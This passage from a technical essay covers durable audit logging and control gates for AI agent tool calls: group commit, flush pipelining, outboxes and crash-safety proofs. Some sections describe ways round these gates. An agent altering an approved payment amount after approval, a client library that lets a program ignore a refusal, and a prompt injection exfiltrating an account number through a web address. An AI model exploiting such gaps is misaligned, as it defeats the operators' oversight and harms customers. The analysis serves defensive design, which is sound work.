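Gray makes the same distinction in *The Transaction Concept* (1981). He calls an action "unprotected" if nobody needs to undo or redo it, such as writing to a temporary file. Ordinary database updates are "protected", because the system must be able to undo or redo them. Actions on the physical world, such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps, are "real", and the system must defer them until the transaction commits. Until then it keeps them in the log as work still to do, numbered so that it can discard duplicates after a crash. The record-first rule extends this treatment of real actions to every tool call.

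The only remedy for a mistaken real action is another action. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid a worker makes a second payment. A company can likewise ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer has had the money in the meantime.

Some of an agent's actions are protected in Gray's sense. If an action only changes rows in the database that also holds the agent's audit log, one transaction can contain both the change and its log record. A single flush then makes both durable, and a crash leaves both or neither.

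Real actions can require many more flushes than database updates. A transaction with twenty updates needs only one flush, at the end. An agent that sends twenty e-mails, each of which depends on the reply to the last, has to wait for twenty flushes. It cannot combine them because it does not know what the next e-mail will say until the reply arrives, so it can share each flush only with other agents.

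### One flush for many callers

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru trace group commit to *Implementation Techniques for Main Memory Database Systems* (DeWitt, Katz and colleagues, 1984) and to an article by Dieter Gawlick and David Kinkade in the same journal issue as Helland's. Gawlick and Kinkade describe Fast Path, a high-speed part of IBM's IMS database that dates from 1976, and say that group commit got its name long afterwards.

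In a decision point, group commit would work like this:

1. Each request's thread prepares its audit record, puts it in a queue and waits.
2. A single writer takes all the records in the queue.
3. The writer gives them consecutive positions, links them into the hash chain and appends the whole batch to the log.
4. It flushes the log once.
5. When the flush returns, it replies to every caller whose record was in the batch.
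6. It goes back to the queue, where new records have gathered during the flush.

No caller gets a reply until its record is durable, so each action is still recorded before it runs, just as with separate flushes.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru model the time to flush a batch of K records as a fixed cost plus a small cost per record:

F(K) = F0 + K × d

The log then stores K / F(K) records a second. Suppose that F0 is 4 ms, about what Beshane measured, and that each record adds 0.02 ms:

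| Records per flush | Time per flush | Records per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.02 ms | 249 |
| 10 | 4.2 ms | 2,381 |
| 100 | 6 ms | 16,667 |
| 1,000 | 24 ms | 41,667 |

With 100 records in each batch, throughput is 67 times as high as with one, while each flush takes 50% longer. Larger batches add progressively less, because throughput cannot exceed 1/d, which is 50,000 records a second here. Group commit spreads the fixed flush time F0 over the batch but does not reduce the per-record time d. Oathpost's d is more than 10 ms, so group commit would help it little.

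A record that arrives during a flush must wait for that flush to end and then for its own, so the delay can be almost as long as two flushes. Group commit still greatly shortens the wait when the log is busy. With group commit on the same disk, the ten thousand coding agents that would wait 17 seconds per call for Beshane's prototype would typically wait about 6 ms. On average, fewer than two records would arrive during each flush.

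### The lock must not cover the flush

If each append holds a lock until its flush finishes, as in Oathpost, K stays at 1 however many callers are waiting.

Fast Path's designers had to solve this for what Gawlick and Kinkade call hot spots, such as a counter that every transaction updates. They wanted more than 100 transactions a second and concluded that they could not keep the counter locked while the log was written to disk. In Fast Path, a transaction takes its locks, copies its log records into a buffer in memory, applies its changes and releases the locks after only a few milliseconds. Its results stay inside the system until the buffer has been written to disk, which happens when the buffer fills, a time limit expires or another part of IMS forces the write.

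A transaction can therefore read a counter value that is not yet durable. This is harmless because the reading transaction's record comes later in the same log, and its reply has to wait for a flush that covers both records. A hash chain can work the same way. Record 813 may contain the hash of record 812 before record 812 is durable, as long as the writer waits until both records are durable before acknowledging either.

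Batches also need a shared log. Tandem's system had kept a separate buffer of commit records in each of up to sixteen processors. Helland calculates that at 100 transactions a second, each buffer would receive only 6.25 records a second, so waiting for two or three would delay customers too long. At the same rate, a single buffer could write ten records every tenth of a second. A company that gives every agent its own hash chain should therefore still send all the chains to one log file. PostgreSQL does this for Oathpost, since everything in the database goes through the same write-ahead log.

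### Whether to wait for a fuller batch

The writer could also pause before each flush so that more records can join it. Many databases let the operator set this pause; in PostgreSQL, the setting is commit_delay.

The textbook analysis assumes that records arrive at random, at an average rate of r per second, and that the writer flushes every T seconds. About r × T records then share a flush, so each one's share of the fixed cost is F0 / (r × T). Each record also waits T / 2 on average for the flush to begin. The sum of the two is smallest when

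T* = √(2 × F0 / r)

With a 4 ms flush and 100 records a second, T* is about 9 ms. At 2,000 records a second it is 2 ms, which is shorter than the flush itself. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru show that T* is shorter than the flush time F0 whenever the rate exceeds 2 / F0, which is 500 records a second for a 4 ms flush. Above that threshold, the timer always runs out before the disk is free, so the writer behaves exactly as if it had no timer. For the two kinds of Amazon storage they measured, the thresholds were about 2,200 and 55,000 records a second.

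Below the threshold, a pause can reduce the total of disk time and callers' time, but the formula gives a millisecond of each equal weight. If the disk stores only audit records and is idle half the time, saving flushes doesn't benefit the operator, and the pause makes the agents wait longer.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru recommend flushing whenever the disk is free and there is something to write. Batches then grow and shrink with the load, because a busier system collects more records during each flush. The policy works particularly well when callers wait for their replies. If all 32 clients of a database are already waiting, no more records can join the batch, so delaying the flush only leaves the disk idle.

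The size of the batches follows from the earlier formula for N callers that pause for Z seconds between requests and wait W seconds for each reply. Throughput is N / (Z + W), and a disk that flushes without a break stores K / F(K) records a second. Setting the two equal gives

K = N × F(K) / (Z + W)

For 100,000 coding agents with 24-second pauses and the flush times in the table, K is about 18. The log would store about 4,170 records a second, and each call would wait 6 or 7 ms.

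Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested the theory in a simulator with 2 to 256 clients. The equation predicted batch sizes to within 10% and throughput to within 7%. Flushing immediately came within a median of 0.1% of the best timer they could find with full knowledge of each load. With flush times from Amazon's storage, the gap was 1.3% on the slower network volume and 0.1% on the local drive.

Their test on a real PostgreSQL database, with its log on the network volume, gave less clear results. With 32 clients and about 6,600 transactions a second, a commit_delay of zero was within about 10% of the best setting, and longer delays showed no consistent effect. With two clients, which put the load below the threshold, the best setting beat zero by about 17%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that the volume's speed varied and that the benchmark had other bottlenecks, so the 17% is weak evidence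 for a pause even at low load.

Unlike these database clients, agents send requests at a rate that barely changes when replies are delayed by a few milliseconds. Each agent waits for its reply, but its 24-second pause is much longer than a flush. Requests from a large population of agents therefore behave much like random arrivals at a steady rate, as the square-root formula assumes. The simulator also covered random arrivals with sudden changes in the rate. With a timer tuned for quiet periods, the combined penalty for delays and flushes was 1.44 times what it would have been with perfect foresight. The ratio was 1.34 for a rule that needs no tuning and flushes once the delays it has caused add up to the penalty for one flush. This modest advantage is another argument against fixed timers.

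A long fixed interval between flushes can greatly delay replies. In *Weakly Durable High-Performance Transactions*, Chang, Chen and Ko (2021) varied the interval in their storage system, AciKV, from 1 ms to 100 seconds. When every caller had to wait for the next flush, longer intervals raised both throughput and delay. At 300,000 operations a second, the delay was about 100,000 times as long as when AciKV replied without waiting, but replying without waiting gives up the guarantee that the record-first rule depends on. AciKV also reorganises its index and writes out changed pages at each flush, so it needs far longer intervals than a plain log would.

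### From 124 to 11,984 a second

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measures group commit in SoundGate, a control layer for agents. SoundGate runs as a separate process and must release each consequential tool call before the call runs. It holds calls that need a person's approval and refuses repeated calls and calls from cancelled runs. In its durable mode, SoundGate logs each release and replies only after a flush that covers the entry. One writer thread groups entries into batches of up to 512 and doesn't wait for a batch to fill.

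The test ran on a Linux workstation with an eight-core AMD processor and an NVMe drive. Each caller had its own connection and requested permission for a new action that needed no approval. It waited for the answer, then immediately sent another request.

| Callers | Releases per second | Median delay | p99 delay | Average entries per flush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 9.7 ms | 10.6 ms | 1 |
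| 8 | 715 | 10.5 ms | 12.0 ms | 5.3 |
| 32 | 2,397 | 10.8 ms | 14.1 ms | 26.6 |
| 128 | 11,984 | 6.9 ms | 17.2 ms | 116.4 |

Throughput rose almost a hundredfold, and the median delay did not get worse. Dividing the releases by the batch sizes gives between 90 and 135 flushes a second at every load, so the disk flushed no faster with 128 callers than with one. Nearly all the gain came from larger batches. The batches never reached the limit of 512, because there were never that many callers waiting.

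Group commit doesn't help a single caller, and one agent can seldom fill a batch. Khan also ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, and found that only about one in seven of the turns that used tools contained parallel calls. These were overwhelmingly requests to read data. A company would need more than a hundred agents waiting for permission at once to reach 11,984 releases a second. With fewer agents, the log would handle fewer actions a second, but there would also be fewer to record.

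Khan compared this with a version of SoundGate that flushed every entry separately. On a small virtual machine with one processor core, extra callers did not raise that version's throughput, since they only queued for the lock around each flush. On the workstation, its throughput rose from 130 releases a second with one caller to 1,295 with 32. Khan attributes the increase to the file system and the drive combining flushes on their own. That would require several flushes to be in progress at once, which the lock should prevent, so the increase remains somewhat puzzling. Deliberate batching was still almost twice as fast with 32 callers, and it did not depend on the file system and drive to combine flushes.

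Flush times varied about 20-fold across Khan's own environments and sessions, so the absolute numbers do not carry over to other machines. SoundGate's log entries are also very small. A synthetic log of 1,706,000 entries took up 107 megabytes, or about 63 bytes per entry, which is enough to record which calls the gate released or blocked but not which policy applied. Beshane's prototype took 0.032 ms to build, hash, sign and append a fuller record. If SoundGate's writer did the same work for each of the 116 entries in a batch, the batch would take nearly 4 ms longer, and throughput would fall from 11,984 releases a second to roughly 8,700.

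### Why a crash cannot lose an acknowledged record

Khan also gives a short proof that batching is safe. It says that after a crash at any moment, the acknowledged records form a prefix of the durable log, meaning an unbroken run from its beginning. To see why, number the records in log order. At any moment, let *a* be the highest number that the writer has acknowledged, *f* the highest number that a completed flush covers, and *s* the number up to which every record would survive a crash. Then:

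a ≤ f ≤ s

The first inequality holds because the writer never replies before the flush that covers the record has returned. The second holds because a flush returns only when everything appended before it is on stable storage. A crash can therefore interrupt a batch in three ways:

- During the append, the last record may be incomplete. No flush has covered it, so nobody has received permission to act on it, and SoundGate skips it at restart.
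- During the flush, some of the batch may survive. The writer has not acknowledged any of it.
- Between the flush and the replies, the whole batch is durable but some callers never get their answers. The log then has entries for actions that did not run.

In all of these cases, every permission an agent holds is in the log. The lost records are always the newest ones, so the hash chain stays unbroken.

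All of this works only if the file system and the drive finish a flush before reporting it complete, and preserve what they have stored. Khan lists both the fsync call and the drive's cache among the things SoundGate must rely on.

The proof sketch also assumes that a crash damages at most the final record, which seems doubtful for large batches. At 63 bytes each, 116 entries fill nearly two 4-kilobyte blocks, and Chang and colleagues warn that file systems may reorder writes when a crash occurs. If the later block reached the disk and the earlier one did not, the log would be damaged in the middle. SoundGate treats such damage as corruption and will not start until an operator repairs the file. No acknowledged record would be missing, but every agent behind the gate would have to stop.

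Khan tested recovery by killing the SoundGate process and restarting it. The restarted gate still rejected repeated calls and calls from cancelled runs. However, killing a process does not clear the operating system's memory, so the records would have survived even if they had never been flushed to disk. A real power cut, or a faithful simulation of one, would be a better test of the flush.

### When the log is no longer the bottleneck

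Janus also uses group commit, and Arslan measured its log separately from the complete decision path. The log accepted 83,765 records a second from 64 producers, 195,393 from 256, and 315,106 from 1,024. The 99th-percentile delay was 0.97 ms with 64 producers, but it exceeded Arslan's limit of 10 ms with 1,024.

Arslan suspects that the virtual disk in these tests confirmed flushes it never made, and the measured throughput supports this. If each of 256 producers waits for its record to be confirmed before sending another, 195,393 records a second implies an average wait of 1.3 ms. A flush took about 4 ms on Beshane's Mac. Arslan's machine was also a Mac laptop, and 4 ms flushes would have limited 256 waiting producers to 64,000 records a second. The two machines' drives may differ, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

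The complete path was far slower. Arslan timed a gated step from the agent's proposal, through the checks and the durable record, to the final commit, and set a budget of 25 ms for the median:

| Steps in progress | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 1, with an empty log | 5.39 ms |
| 8, with 2,000 earlier workflows in the log | 13.46 ms |
| 64 | 22.70 to 26.77 ms over fourteen runs |
| 256 | 65.90 ms |

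With 64 steps in progress, half of the fourteen runs missed the budget. With 256, the median was more than two and a half times the budget. A run with 1,024 used up the virtual machine's 16 gigabytes of memory.

Under heavy load, Janus spent most of its time reading facts from its log and copying the log into database tables, rather than evaluating rules or appending records. It decides each step using only facts in the log, such as a balance that an earlier step looked up. The tables make these facts quick to find, but a decision has to wait until the tables have caught up with the log.

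Little's law gives a rough estimate of the log's spare capacity. If the average delay was close to the median, 256 steps in progress at 65.9 ms each works out to about 3,900 steps a second. A hundred runs of Arslan's lending workflow, each with up to four steps, produced 1,566 records, or roughly four or five per step. At that ratio, the busiest test would have written fewer than 20,000 records a second, about a tenth of what the log accepted when tested alone on the same virtual disk.

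## Pipelining: continuing work while the record is written

Group commit lets many records share one flush, but every caller still waits for that flush, and the thread handling the call is often idle while it waits. Pipelining uses that time for other work. This satisfies the record-first rule as long as no action starts before its own record is durable.

### The reply waits while the worker moves on

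*Aether* (Johnson, Pandis and colleagues, 2010) proposed a database technique called *flush pipelining*. A database normally gives each transaction to a worker thread. Under ordinary group commit, the worker hands its record to the log and sleeps until the flush finishes. The operating system uses several microseconds of processor time whenever it puts a thread to sleep or wakes one, and this adds up on a busy server.

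With flush pipelining, a worker appends a transaction's record to the log, queues the unfinished transaction there and starts another. A separate thread flushes the log and reports which transactions have become durable. A worker then resumes each durable transaction and sends its reply.

The worker in a decision point would append the record for the 450-dollar refund and begin checking another agent's call. The decision point would still send the "allow" for the refund only after the record is flushed.

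Johnson and colleagues tested this on a server that could run 64 threads at once. On TPC-B, a simulated banking workload, throughput rose by up to 22%. On a very short transaction that updates a mobile phone's location, flush pipelining and early lock release together raised throughput by 68%. Flush pipelining matched the throughput of asynchronous commit without breaking the record-first rule. Individual replies took longer because they still waited for the disk.

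These gains came from a database handling tens of thousands of transactions a second. A decision point handling 500 calls a second would probably spend less than 1% of one processor core putting threads to sleep and waking them, so avoiding that work would help much less.

### Releasing the lock before the flush

*Early lock release* could help a small system more. A transaction releases its locks as soon as its record has a place in the log, and only its reply waits for the flush. IBM's Fast Path already worked this way, and Johnson and colleagues credit DeWitt and colleagues with observing that it can be safe.

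Suppose agent A records a manager's decision to raise a refund budget from 500 to 1,000 dollars. The decision point appends record 812, updates the budget in memory and releases the lock. Agent B then asks to pay a 900-dollar refund, and the decision point allows it and appends record 813. Neither record is durable yet. If B's payment went out now, a crash might leave a 900-dollar refund with no record of the larger budget that justified it.

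The log's order prevents this, as it does with Fast Path's counters. B gets its reply only when record 813 is durable, and by then record 812 is already durable.

Johnson and colleagues give two conditions for this to work:

- The record of any transaction that used the new value must reach the disk after the record of the transaction that wrote it.
- If the earlier transaction fails, every transaction that depends on it must fail too.

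Most databases meet the second condition easily. After appending its final record, a transaction does nothing except release its locks, so only a crash can undo it. A decision point would likewise have to finish every check before appending. If a flush returned an error, the decision point would also have to withhold replies for all later records that relied on the lost ones.

Requests that write no record may also have to wait. If a dashboard reads and displays the new 1,000-dollar budget before record 812 is durable, a person may act on a figure that a crash then erases. The system should therefore hold its reply to the dashboard until the record is durable.

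The size of the gain depends on the disk and on how often transactions need the same lock. In the TPC-B tests, early lock release made the database up to 35 times as fast with a simulated 10 ms disk, and about twice as fast with a 0.1 ms flash drive. It made little difference when transactions rarely needed the same data. The gain also shrank when nearly all of them did, because they then queued for the lock even without a flush. A hash chain in which every append takes the same lock is close to this last case, so its gain depends on how much of the locked time the flush takes up. The flush takes up nearly all of that time in Beshane's prototype but only about a fifth in Oathpost.

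### Only output has to wait

An operating system can apply the same idea to whole programs. In *Rethink the Sync*, Nightingale and colleagues (2006) argued that a program can keep running while the disk saves what it wrote to a file. Only the program's output, such as text on a screen or a message sent over a network, has to wait for the disk, because that is all anyone outside the computer can see. They called this *external synchrony* and built it into xsyncfs, a modified version of the Linux file system ext3.

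When a program writes a file, xsyncfs returns immediately and marks the program as dependent on data that is not yet on disk. If the program then produces output, the operating system holds that output until the data is on disk. A second program that reads the first one's data is marked too, so its output also waits. Any waiting output triggers a flush. Otherwise, xsyncfs can let writes accumulate for up to five seconds.

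The table compares xsyncfs with two configurations of ext3. One is fast but can lose data in a power cut, and the other flushes the drive's cache to prevent that.

| Benchmark | Compared with fast ext3 | Compared with ext3 that survives a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| PostMark, many operations on small files | within 7% | more than 100 times as fast |
| Unpacking and building the Apache web server | within 3% | more than 11 times as fast |
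| MySQL database, one client | 11% more transactions | 3 times as many transactions |
| MySQL database, 20 clients | about the same | 22% more transactions |
| SPECweb99, a web server with 50 connections | within 8% | 7% higher throughput |

PostMark produces no output while it runs, so xsyncfs could let its writes accumulate. The web server replies to every request, and each reply had to wait for any unflushed data it depended on, which left little to gain. On MySQL, the advantage of xsyncfs shrank as clients were added and disappeared at 32, because with more clients the database could group its own flushes.

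An agent that mostly calls outside services resembles the web server, since nearly every step sends a message. An agent that edits and tests code in a closed environment is closer to PostMark or the Apache build. The absolute speedups are out of date because the tests used a hard disk from the mid-2000s, but the difference between the workloads should still hold.

Nightingale and colleagues also tested durability by cutting the power. One computer wrote data continuously and, after each write, sent a message to a second computer, which logged it. After the power cut, they checked whether the disk held every write in the log. It did with xsyncfs, but with ext3 it did only when ext3 flushed the drive's cache. This is a stronger test than killing a process, although they ran only four trials of each configuration.

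### What an agent may do during the flush

External synchrony suggests a weaker version of the record-first rule for work that stays inside the system. If visible(*a*) is the first moment at which anyone outside could notice action *a*, the weaker rule is:

visible(a) happened ⇒ durable(a) < visible(a)

For a payment, the two rules have the same effect, because the payment provider sees the request at once. They differ for a tool call that reads a file in the agent's *sandbox*, a closed environment that the operator can delete. The strict rule makes this read wait for its record, like any other tool call, while the weaker rule lets it run during the flush, provided that a crash also erases everything the agent learned from it.

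Several other kinds of work can overlap with the flush under either rule:

- The decision point can check other calls. It must finish checking the refund before writing the refund's record, since the record contains the decision.
- The enforcement point can prepare the refund request, for example by converting the amount and account number into the payment provider's format. It must not contact the provider yet.
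- The model can continue reasoning, for example by drafting the e-mail that will tell the customer about the refund. It can't use the result of the refund, which doesn't exist yet.

The arguments must not change once the record is written. Arslan found that Janus allowed an action's arguments to change while it was waiting for approval. After an approver agreed to an amount of 100, the agent changed its proposal to 1,000,000, and Janus applied the approval to the new amount. Each record looked correct on its own, so the audit tool did not detect the change. Arslan fixed this by tying each approval to the exact proposal, then found five more ways around the fix and closed them. An enforcement point that prepares a request during the flush should likewise compare it with the recorded arguments before sending it.

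Further reasoning is less private if another company hosts the model, because each request to the model is a network message, which xsyncfs would hold back. Letting the model continue still seems reasonable, since operators generally treat the model provider as part of their own system and the record-first rule covers tool calls. But if the prompt contains data from a tool call, the provider may receive that data before the call's record is durable.

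Reads from outside the sandbox raise the same problem. Letting a web search overlap with writing the record is risky, even though the search changes nothing on the company's side, because the search terms can carry data out. If hidden instructions on a web page persuade an agent to request an address that contains a customer's account number, the owner of that address learns the number even if the agent never uses the reply. Some reads also have side effects, such as marking an e-mail as read or using up a paid quota. Nightingale and colleagues treated every network message as output, and an agent system should do the same for any read that leaves the company's control.

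A query to the company's own database is a harder case because no outsider sees it, but auditors often want to know who looked at a medical file or a salary. The decision point could start the query during the flush and withhold the answer from the model until the record is durable. A crash during the flush could then leave an unrecorded query, but nobody would have received the answer. This satisfies the weaker rule but not the strict one, and it saves only a few milliseconds, so the strict rule seems better for sensitive data.

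### Holding the action in an outbox

Some component has to hold the payment back until the flush finishes. An *outbox* does this by storing actions that an agent has requested but the system has not yet sent. Arslan built one into Janus, in a proxy that stands between the agent and a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol. For a call with an effect in the outside world, the proxy:

1. receives the call and places it in the outbox;
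2. waits until the decision is durable in the log and the workflow that the call belongs to has committed;
3. writes a durable entry saying that it is releasing the action;
4. sends the call to the tool server.

If Janus refuses the call, the tool server never receives it. The agent can't skip the wait unless it has another route to the payment system. A stop command can still cancel an action while it is in the outbox.

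Arslan's crash tests included an action held in the outbox. The tests killed the coordinating process at every transition and restarted it, and the outcome was always the same as in an uninterrupted run.

Janus also offers a Python library, which gives a weaker guarantee. The library requests a decision, waits for the durable record and then lets the agent's own program carry out the action. A program that ignored a refusal could still make the payment. The log would show the refusal, and only the payment provider's records would show the payment. Arslan calls this "cooperative admission" because it works only if the program obeys the decision. Oathpost's client library also depends on the program's cooperation.

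The library can also run an irreversible step too early. Janus can check some conditions before a step runs and others just before its effect is released. If an irreversible step has only the second kind, the library runs it before Janus has decided whether those conditions hold. The proxy holds the step's effect until they pass.

All of Arslan's tests with a real model, including the fifty loan applications, used the library. The proxy version of the lending workflow ran with scripted agents. The tests therefore show that a well-behaved program waits for its record, but not whether the outbox would hold back a real model that was looking for a way around it.

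An outbox can let the agent continue before the action has run. For an e-mail, the proxy could reply "accepted" at once, and the agent could plan its next step while the e-mail waited for the flush. The agent would have to treat the e-mail as not yet sent. An outbox would be useless for a database query, because the agent needs the answer to continue.

### When one agent relies on another

Suppose agent A works out that a customer is owed 450 dollars and passes this figure to agent B, which makes the payment. If A's record is not durable when B pays, a crash can leave a properly recorded refund with no trace of the calculation behind it. B's payment must therefore wait for A's record as well as its own. If deps(*b*) is the set of records that action *b* relies on, directly or through other agents, then:

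ran(b) ⇒ durable(r) < start(b), for b's own record and every record r in deps(b)

With one shared log, this happens automatically if A's record comes before B's. With separate logs, B's record can become durable while A's is still in memory, so the system has to track the dependence explicitly.

Microsoft's Netherite runs workflows written with Durable Functions, a tool for building cloud programs that can resume after a crash. It divides the workflows into partitions, typically 12 to 32, each with its own log. *Serverless Workflows with Durable Functions and Netherite* (Burckhardt, Kallas and colleagues, 2021) describes two levels of *speculation*, which means continuing with a result before it is durably stored.

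With local speculation, a step can use another step's result immediately if both are in the same partition. Messages to other partitions wait in an outbox. After a crash, the partition returns to the last durable point in its log, which removes every later step and everything that relied on it.

With global speculation, messages to other partitions leave at once too. If agents A and B were workflows in different partitions, it would work like this:

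1. A's partition appends the calculation at position 812 of its log and sends the result to B, labelled 812, before the flush.
2. B uses the result, but B's partition does not make any step that relied on it durable yet.
3. When position 812 is durable, A's partition sends a confirmation, and B's partition can store its own steps.

Suppose A's partition crashes when its log is durable only up to position 811. It restarts from there and announces that position to the other partitions. B's partition detects that it used a result labelled 812, so it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays its log up to a point that doesn't rely on the lost result. It then announces its new position, because other partitions may have relied on B.

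The rollback removes both the messages between workflows and the changes to their stored state. It is needed because A may not produce the same answer twice. A language model could return 430 dollars on the second attempt, and without the rollback B might still be working with 450.

A rollback cannot undo an e-mail or a payment, and Netherite does not hold these back until the step that caused them is durable. A step can start a task in its own partition before the step is durable, and that task might send an e-mail. *Netherite* (Burckhardt, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2022) states that the system guarantees only that calls to outside services happen at least once, and that pipelining can cause more of them to be repeated after a crash. Netherite's method therefore follows the record-first rule only if the system adds an outbox for outside actions.

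The 2022 version of Netherite kept local speculation, under the name "pipelining", but disabled global speculation because one crash could force many partitions to roll back, which might disrupt the whole service.

For agents, there is even less reason to speculate across logs. Local pipelining cut the median time for a sequence of ten very short tasks by a factor of 7.7, but it saved only 8% for an image recognition workflow, whose tasks took much longer than the storage operations. An agent is more like the image workflow. If agent B's model takes five seconds to respond, withholding agent A's result until a 4 ms flush finishes adds less than 0.1% to the time, but a rollback could discard several model responses that the company has already paid for. Passing on only durable results is simpler and adds almost no delay at these speeds.

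### A 4 ms flush and 3 ms of other work

Suppose three agents request refunds at the same moment, and the decision point has just checked the requests. The log flushes each record separately, which takes 4 ms. Each agent's enforcement point also needs 3 ms to prepare the payment request, which it can do while waiting for the flush or afterward.

| Refund | Flush of its record | Payment starts if preparation comes after the flush | Payment starts if preparation overlaps |
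|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 ms | 7 ms | 4 ms |
| 2 | 4 to 8 ms | 11 ms | 8 ms |
| 3 | 8 to 12 ms | 15 ms | 12 ms |

Every payment starts 3 ms earlier with pipelining. But the payments are 4 ms apart in both columns, because the log completes one flush every 4 ms. The log can therefore write at most 250 records a second, with or without pipelining.

If a refund doesn't have to queue, a flush of length *F* and overlappable work of length *w* take *F* + *w* in sequence and max(*F*, *w*) when they overlap, so pipelining can save at most the shorter of the two. If 400 requests a second arrived at this log, 1,500 records would be waiting after ten seconds. The newest would wait about six seconds, so saving 3 ms would make no practical difference.

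Pipelining can still raise throughput when the log has spare capacity. For example, a decision point with a single worker that spends 3 ms checking each call and then waits 4 ms for a flush handles one call every 7 ms, or about 143 a second. If the worker moves on to the next call during the flush, it can check 333 a second, but the log still accepts only 250. Johnson and colleagues achieved their 68% in the same way, because threads and locks had been limiting the database while the log had spare capacity.

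The log can exceed 250 calls a second only if records share flushes. If refunds 2 and 3 shared the flush from 4 to 8 ms, both payments could start at about 8 ms. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru say flush pipelining makes such batches form without tuning, because workers that don't wait for the disk keep adding records while it is busy. In the single-worker example, the log would then keep up with all 333 calls a second, and the 3 ms of checking would become the limit.

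## How batching can let an action run without a record

Group commit keeps the record-first rule because its writer acknowledges a record only after the flush that covers it. Pipelining keeps the rule because the action still waits for that acknowledgement. A small change to either can break the rule, often without causing a visible error.

Every batching scheme has to pass the same test. Number the records in log order, and let D(t) be the durable end of the log at time t, meaning the highest number for which that record and all earlier ones would survive a crash at that moment. If record i allows action i, then:

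action i starts at time t ⇒ i ≤ D(t)

If the log is durable only through record 811, the agent must not yet send the refund that record 812 allows, even if record 812 is already in the log file.

A decision point cannot measure D directly, so it relies on what the operating system and the drive report. The test can fail if the decision point replies before the flush, the flush does not work, the client stops waiting, or the record does not describe the action that runs.

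### Replying before the flush

Shaw tested whether Oathpost ever returned a decision and then lost its record. In each run, a load generator sent about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds while Shaw broke either the decision point or something it depended on. Most faults lasted from the 20th second to the 40th. Shaw ran each of 13 faults five times, plus five control runs with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The table combines the five runs for each fault and for the control.

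| Fault | Decisions returned | Requests refused | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 |
| Database shut down | 8,347 | 2,792 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 |
| Database frozen | 8,536 | 2,567 | 36 |
| Database network cut, then restored | 8,517 | 2,573 | 49 |
| Database network cut, connections reset | 8,530 | 2,570 | 39 |
| 100 ms added per database round trip | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 |
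| 500 ms added per database round trip | 8,528 | 2,508 | 103 |
| Storage for records full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 |
| Decision point killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 |
| Policy engine killed | 8,304 | 2,835 | 0 |
| Policy engine frozen | 8,412 | 2,727 | 0 |
| Redis killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 |
| Redis frozen | 9,503 | 1,636 | 0 |

Every request had a unique identifier, and the client noted each answer. After each run, a checker compared these notes with the log. Clients received 125,112 decisions, and Shaw found none missing from the log. The checker also found no request with two decision records and no record without a request, and every hash chain passed verification.

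When Oathpost could not write a record, it refused the request. In the full-storage test, Shaw left 512 kilobytes free. Oathpost kept returning decisions for a few seconds until it had used that space, then refused every request until Shaw freed more.

A record is at risk only during the few hundred milliseconds around a fault, so Shaw counts faults instead of decisions. There were only five faults of most kinds, and fifteen kills of the decision point. With so few faults, zero losses in 125,112 decisions does not mean that the risk per decision is tiny.

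A checker that finds no losses might be faulty, so Shaw repeated the database crash with asynchronous commit, which lets the database confirm a record before flushing it. Seven decisions that clients had received were missing, with at least one in each of the five runs. Oathpost had returned all seven between 2 ms before and 75 ms after Shaw issued the kill command. All five chains with missing decisions still passed verification. The same crash under the normal setting lost nothing in five runs. If the setting made no difference, the probability that the five runs with losses would be exactly the five with asynchronous commit is 1 in 252.

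Like Khan's recovery test, Shaw's tests killed processes but never cut the power. They therefore show that Oathpost waits for the database's confirmation, but not that the confirmed records had reached the disk.

PostgreSQL's manual, reproduced on Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit* page, warns against asynchronous commit where "the client will take external actions" that depend on the database remembering the transaction. Its example is a bank recording that a cash machine has paid out money. The same passage says that event logging often doesn't need such a strong guarantee. An agent's audit log is closer to the cash machine example than to ordinary event logging, because under the record-first rule each entry releases an external action.

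### How many actions are at risk

If actions run at a rate of r per second and the log has gone u seconds without a flush, the number of actions whose records a crash could erase is:

E = r × u

If agents run 2,000 actions a second and the log goes 0.2 seconds without a flush, a crash could leave 400 actions without a record. If those actions were $450 refunds, the company would have paid out $180,000 with no evidence of who authorised it.

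The 0.2 seconds is PostgreSQL's default interval between background flushes, but according to the manual, the risk can last up to three times as long, because the background process prefers to write whole pages when it is busy. That would put 1,200 actions at risk. In a message to the PostgreSQL documentation list, kept by The Mail Archive, one contributor objects that even this is not a true maximum, since the operating system may not wake the process on time.

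Shaw's control lost fewer records than the simple formula allows. At 30 requests a second, a 0.2-second gap would put six records at risk, but the average crash lost 1.4, which corresponds to a gap of about 47 ms. At 2,000 actions a second, a 47 ms gap would lose about 93 records per crash. Five crashes are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that a typical loss is well below the maximum.

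A planned restart can have the same effect as a crash. According to the PostgreSQL manual, an "immediate" shutdown loses any asynchronous commits not yet flushed to disk. An operator who uses one to save time could erase the last few hundred audit records without any fault in the system.

The fix is to acknowledge each record only after it has been flushed. PostgreSQL lets each transaction choose its own commit mode, so a company can use asynchronous commit for page-view counts and still wait for each audit record to be flushed. The decision point should set the mode in every append. Otherwise, somebody who changes the default to speed up another part of the database could accidentally weaken the audit log. Unlike asynchronous commit, the commit_delay setting is safe in this respect because every caller still waits for the flush.

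In AciKV, a database by Chang and colleagues, a transaction first commits, and a later call named "persist" makes all committed transactions durable. A decision point using such a database could follow the rule by replying only after the persist call returns.

Beshane lets the client check whether the flush had finished, because each reply from the prototype is a signed receipt that includes this status. In buffered mode, the receipt contains "durable=false". An enforcement point could block any action with such a receipt. A wrong server setting would then stop the agents instead of silently weakening the log.

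### Finding a lost tail

A shortened chain still verifies because each record refers only to the one before it. Record 812 contains the hash of record 811, but nothing in record 811 shows that record 812 ever existed. A crash that erases records 812 to 818 from the end of the chain therefore leaves no broken link.

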